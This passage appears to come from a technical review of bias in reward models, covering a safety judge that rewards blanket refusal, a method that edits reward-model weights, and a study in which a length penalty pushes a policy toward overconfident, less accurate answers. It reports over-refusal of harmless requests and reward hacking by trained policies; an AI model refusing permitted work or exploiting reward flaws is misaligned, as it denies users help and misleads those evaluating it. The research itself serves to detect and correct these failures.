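A policy that refused every request would get a perfect safety score from the ARES judge. Liang and colleagues guard against this by including training examples in which refusing is the wrong response, and they separately measure how often the policy refuses harmless requests. It wrongly refused 7 per cent of them before the safety training and 10 per cent afterwards. Leaving out those training examples raised the score on one safety benchmark from 97 to 99 per cent but raised wrong refusals to 19 per cent, so anyone comparing only the safety scores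 would have preferred the policy that refused more harmless requests.

*BIASREDUCER* avoids wrong labels on individual responses by editing the reward model directly. Many reward models compute their score as $w\cdot h + b$, where $h$ is a list of internal activations for the response, $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, estimate a direction in the activations that goes with an attribute such as length or confidence, and then reduce the weight along that direction. If $c$ is the direction scaled to length 1, the new weights are, apart from a tiny constant in the published formula,

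$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \lambda\,(w\cdot c)\,c$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the edit removes the whole component of the weights along $c$. The researchers choose the $\lambda$ that changes the reward most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data too much. For a new dataset, the method picks the attributes that most affect the reward on that data. It doesn't require labels for which responses are better, but someone has to list the candidate attributes in advance.

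Combining several edits raised the accuracy of five reward models by an average of 8.3 points on RM-Bench-Hard, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. The gain on Arena-StyleConflict is the hardest to interpret. That benchmark tests cases where style and human preference conflict, and four of the five original models scored below 37 per cent on it, well under chance. A reward model that had been overcorrected and now penalised good style could also score well on it.

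### When fixing one bias strengthens another

Removing one bias can lead a policy to exploit a different one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork-V2 reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The penalty was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, and they ran each setting with four random seeds.

The penalty made the responses shorter, as intended. But the policy also began to express more confidence, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the shift.

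This can happen because developers correct a reward model on one set of responses and then train a policy that produces another. Let $\phi$ be a feature such as length, and $g$ the weight that the reward model gives it on a fixed test set, after accounting for the other measured features. A simple repair is

$$\tilde R'(x,y) = \tilde R(x,y) - g\,\phi(x,y)$$

On the test set, the new reward no longer depends on length, because $g$ came from that set. But training on the new reward changes the policy's outputs. If longer answers no longer raise the reward and confident ones still do, the policy can score higher by giving more confident answers, and the test set contains none of these new responses.

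Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only on the fixed test set can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifted the bias or overcorrected it. This holds even if the test set includes the true quality of every response. They reviewed 30 published attempts to reduce biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to rule out both failures.

Their remedy is to optimize against the repaired reward model, by training or by best-of-$n$ sampling, with at least two starting policies. The developer then measures correctness, length, confidence and agreement with the user. Liu, Miao and colleagues did something close to this with one of their edited reward models, using two policies and both kinds of optimization. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 5, found less padding and sycophancy and about the same quality. It did not rate confidence, the feature that replaced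 length in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues.

If the policy shifts to exploiting a new feature after the reward model is repaired, a judge that also scores that feature highly may miss the shift. A judge that is good at rejecting padded answers may be much worse at rejecting short, confident, wrong ones, so its detection rate can fall after a repair even though the judge hasn't changed. Each round of repair therefore needs a new labelled sample, drawn from the outputs of a policy trained against the repaired reward model.
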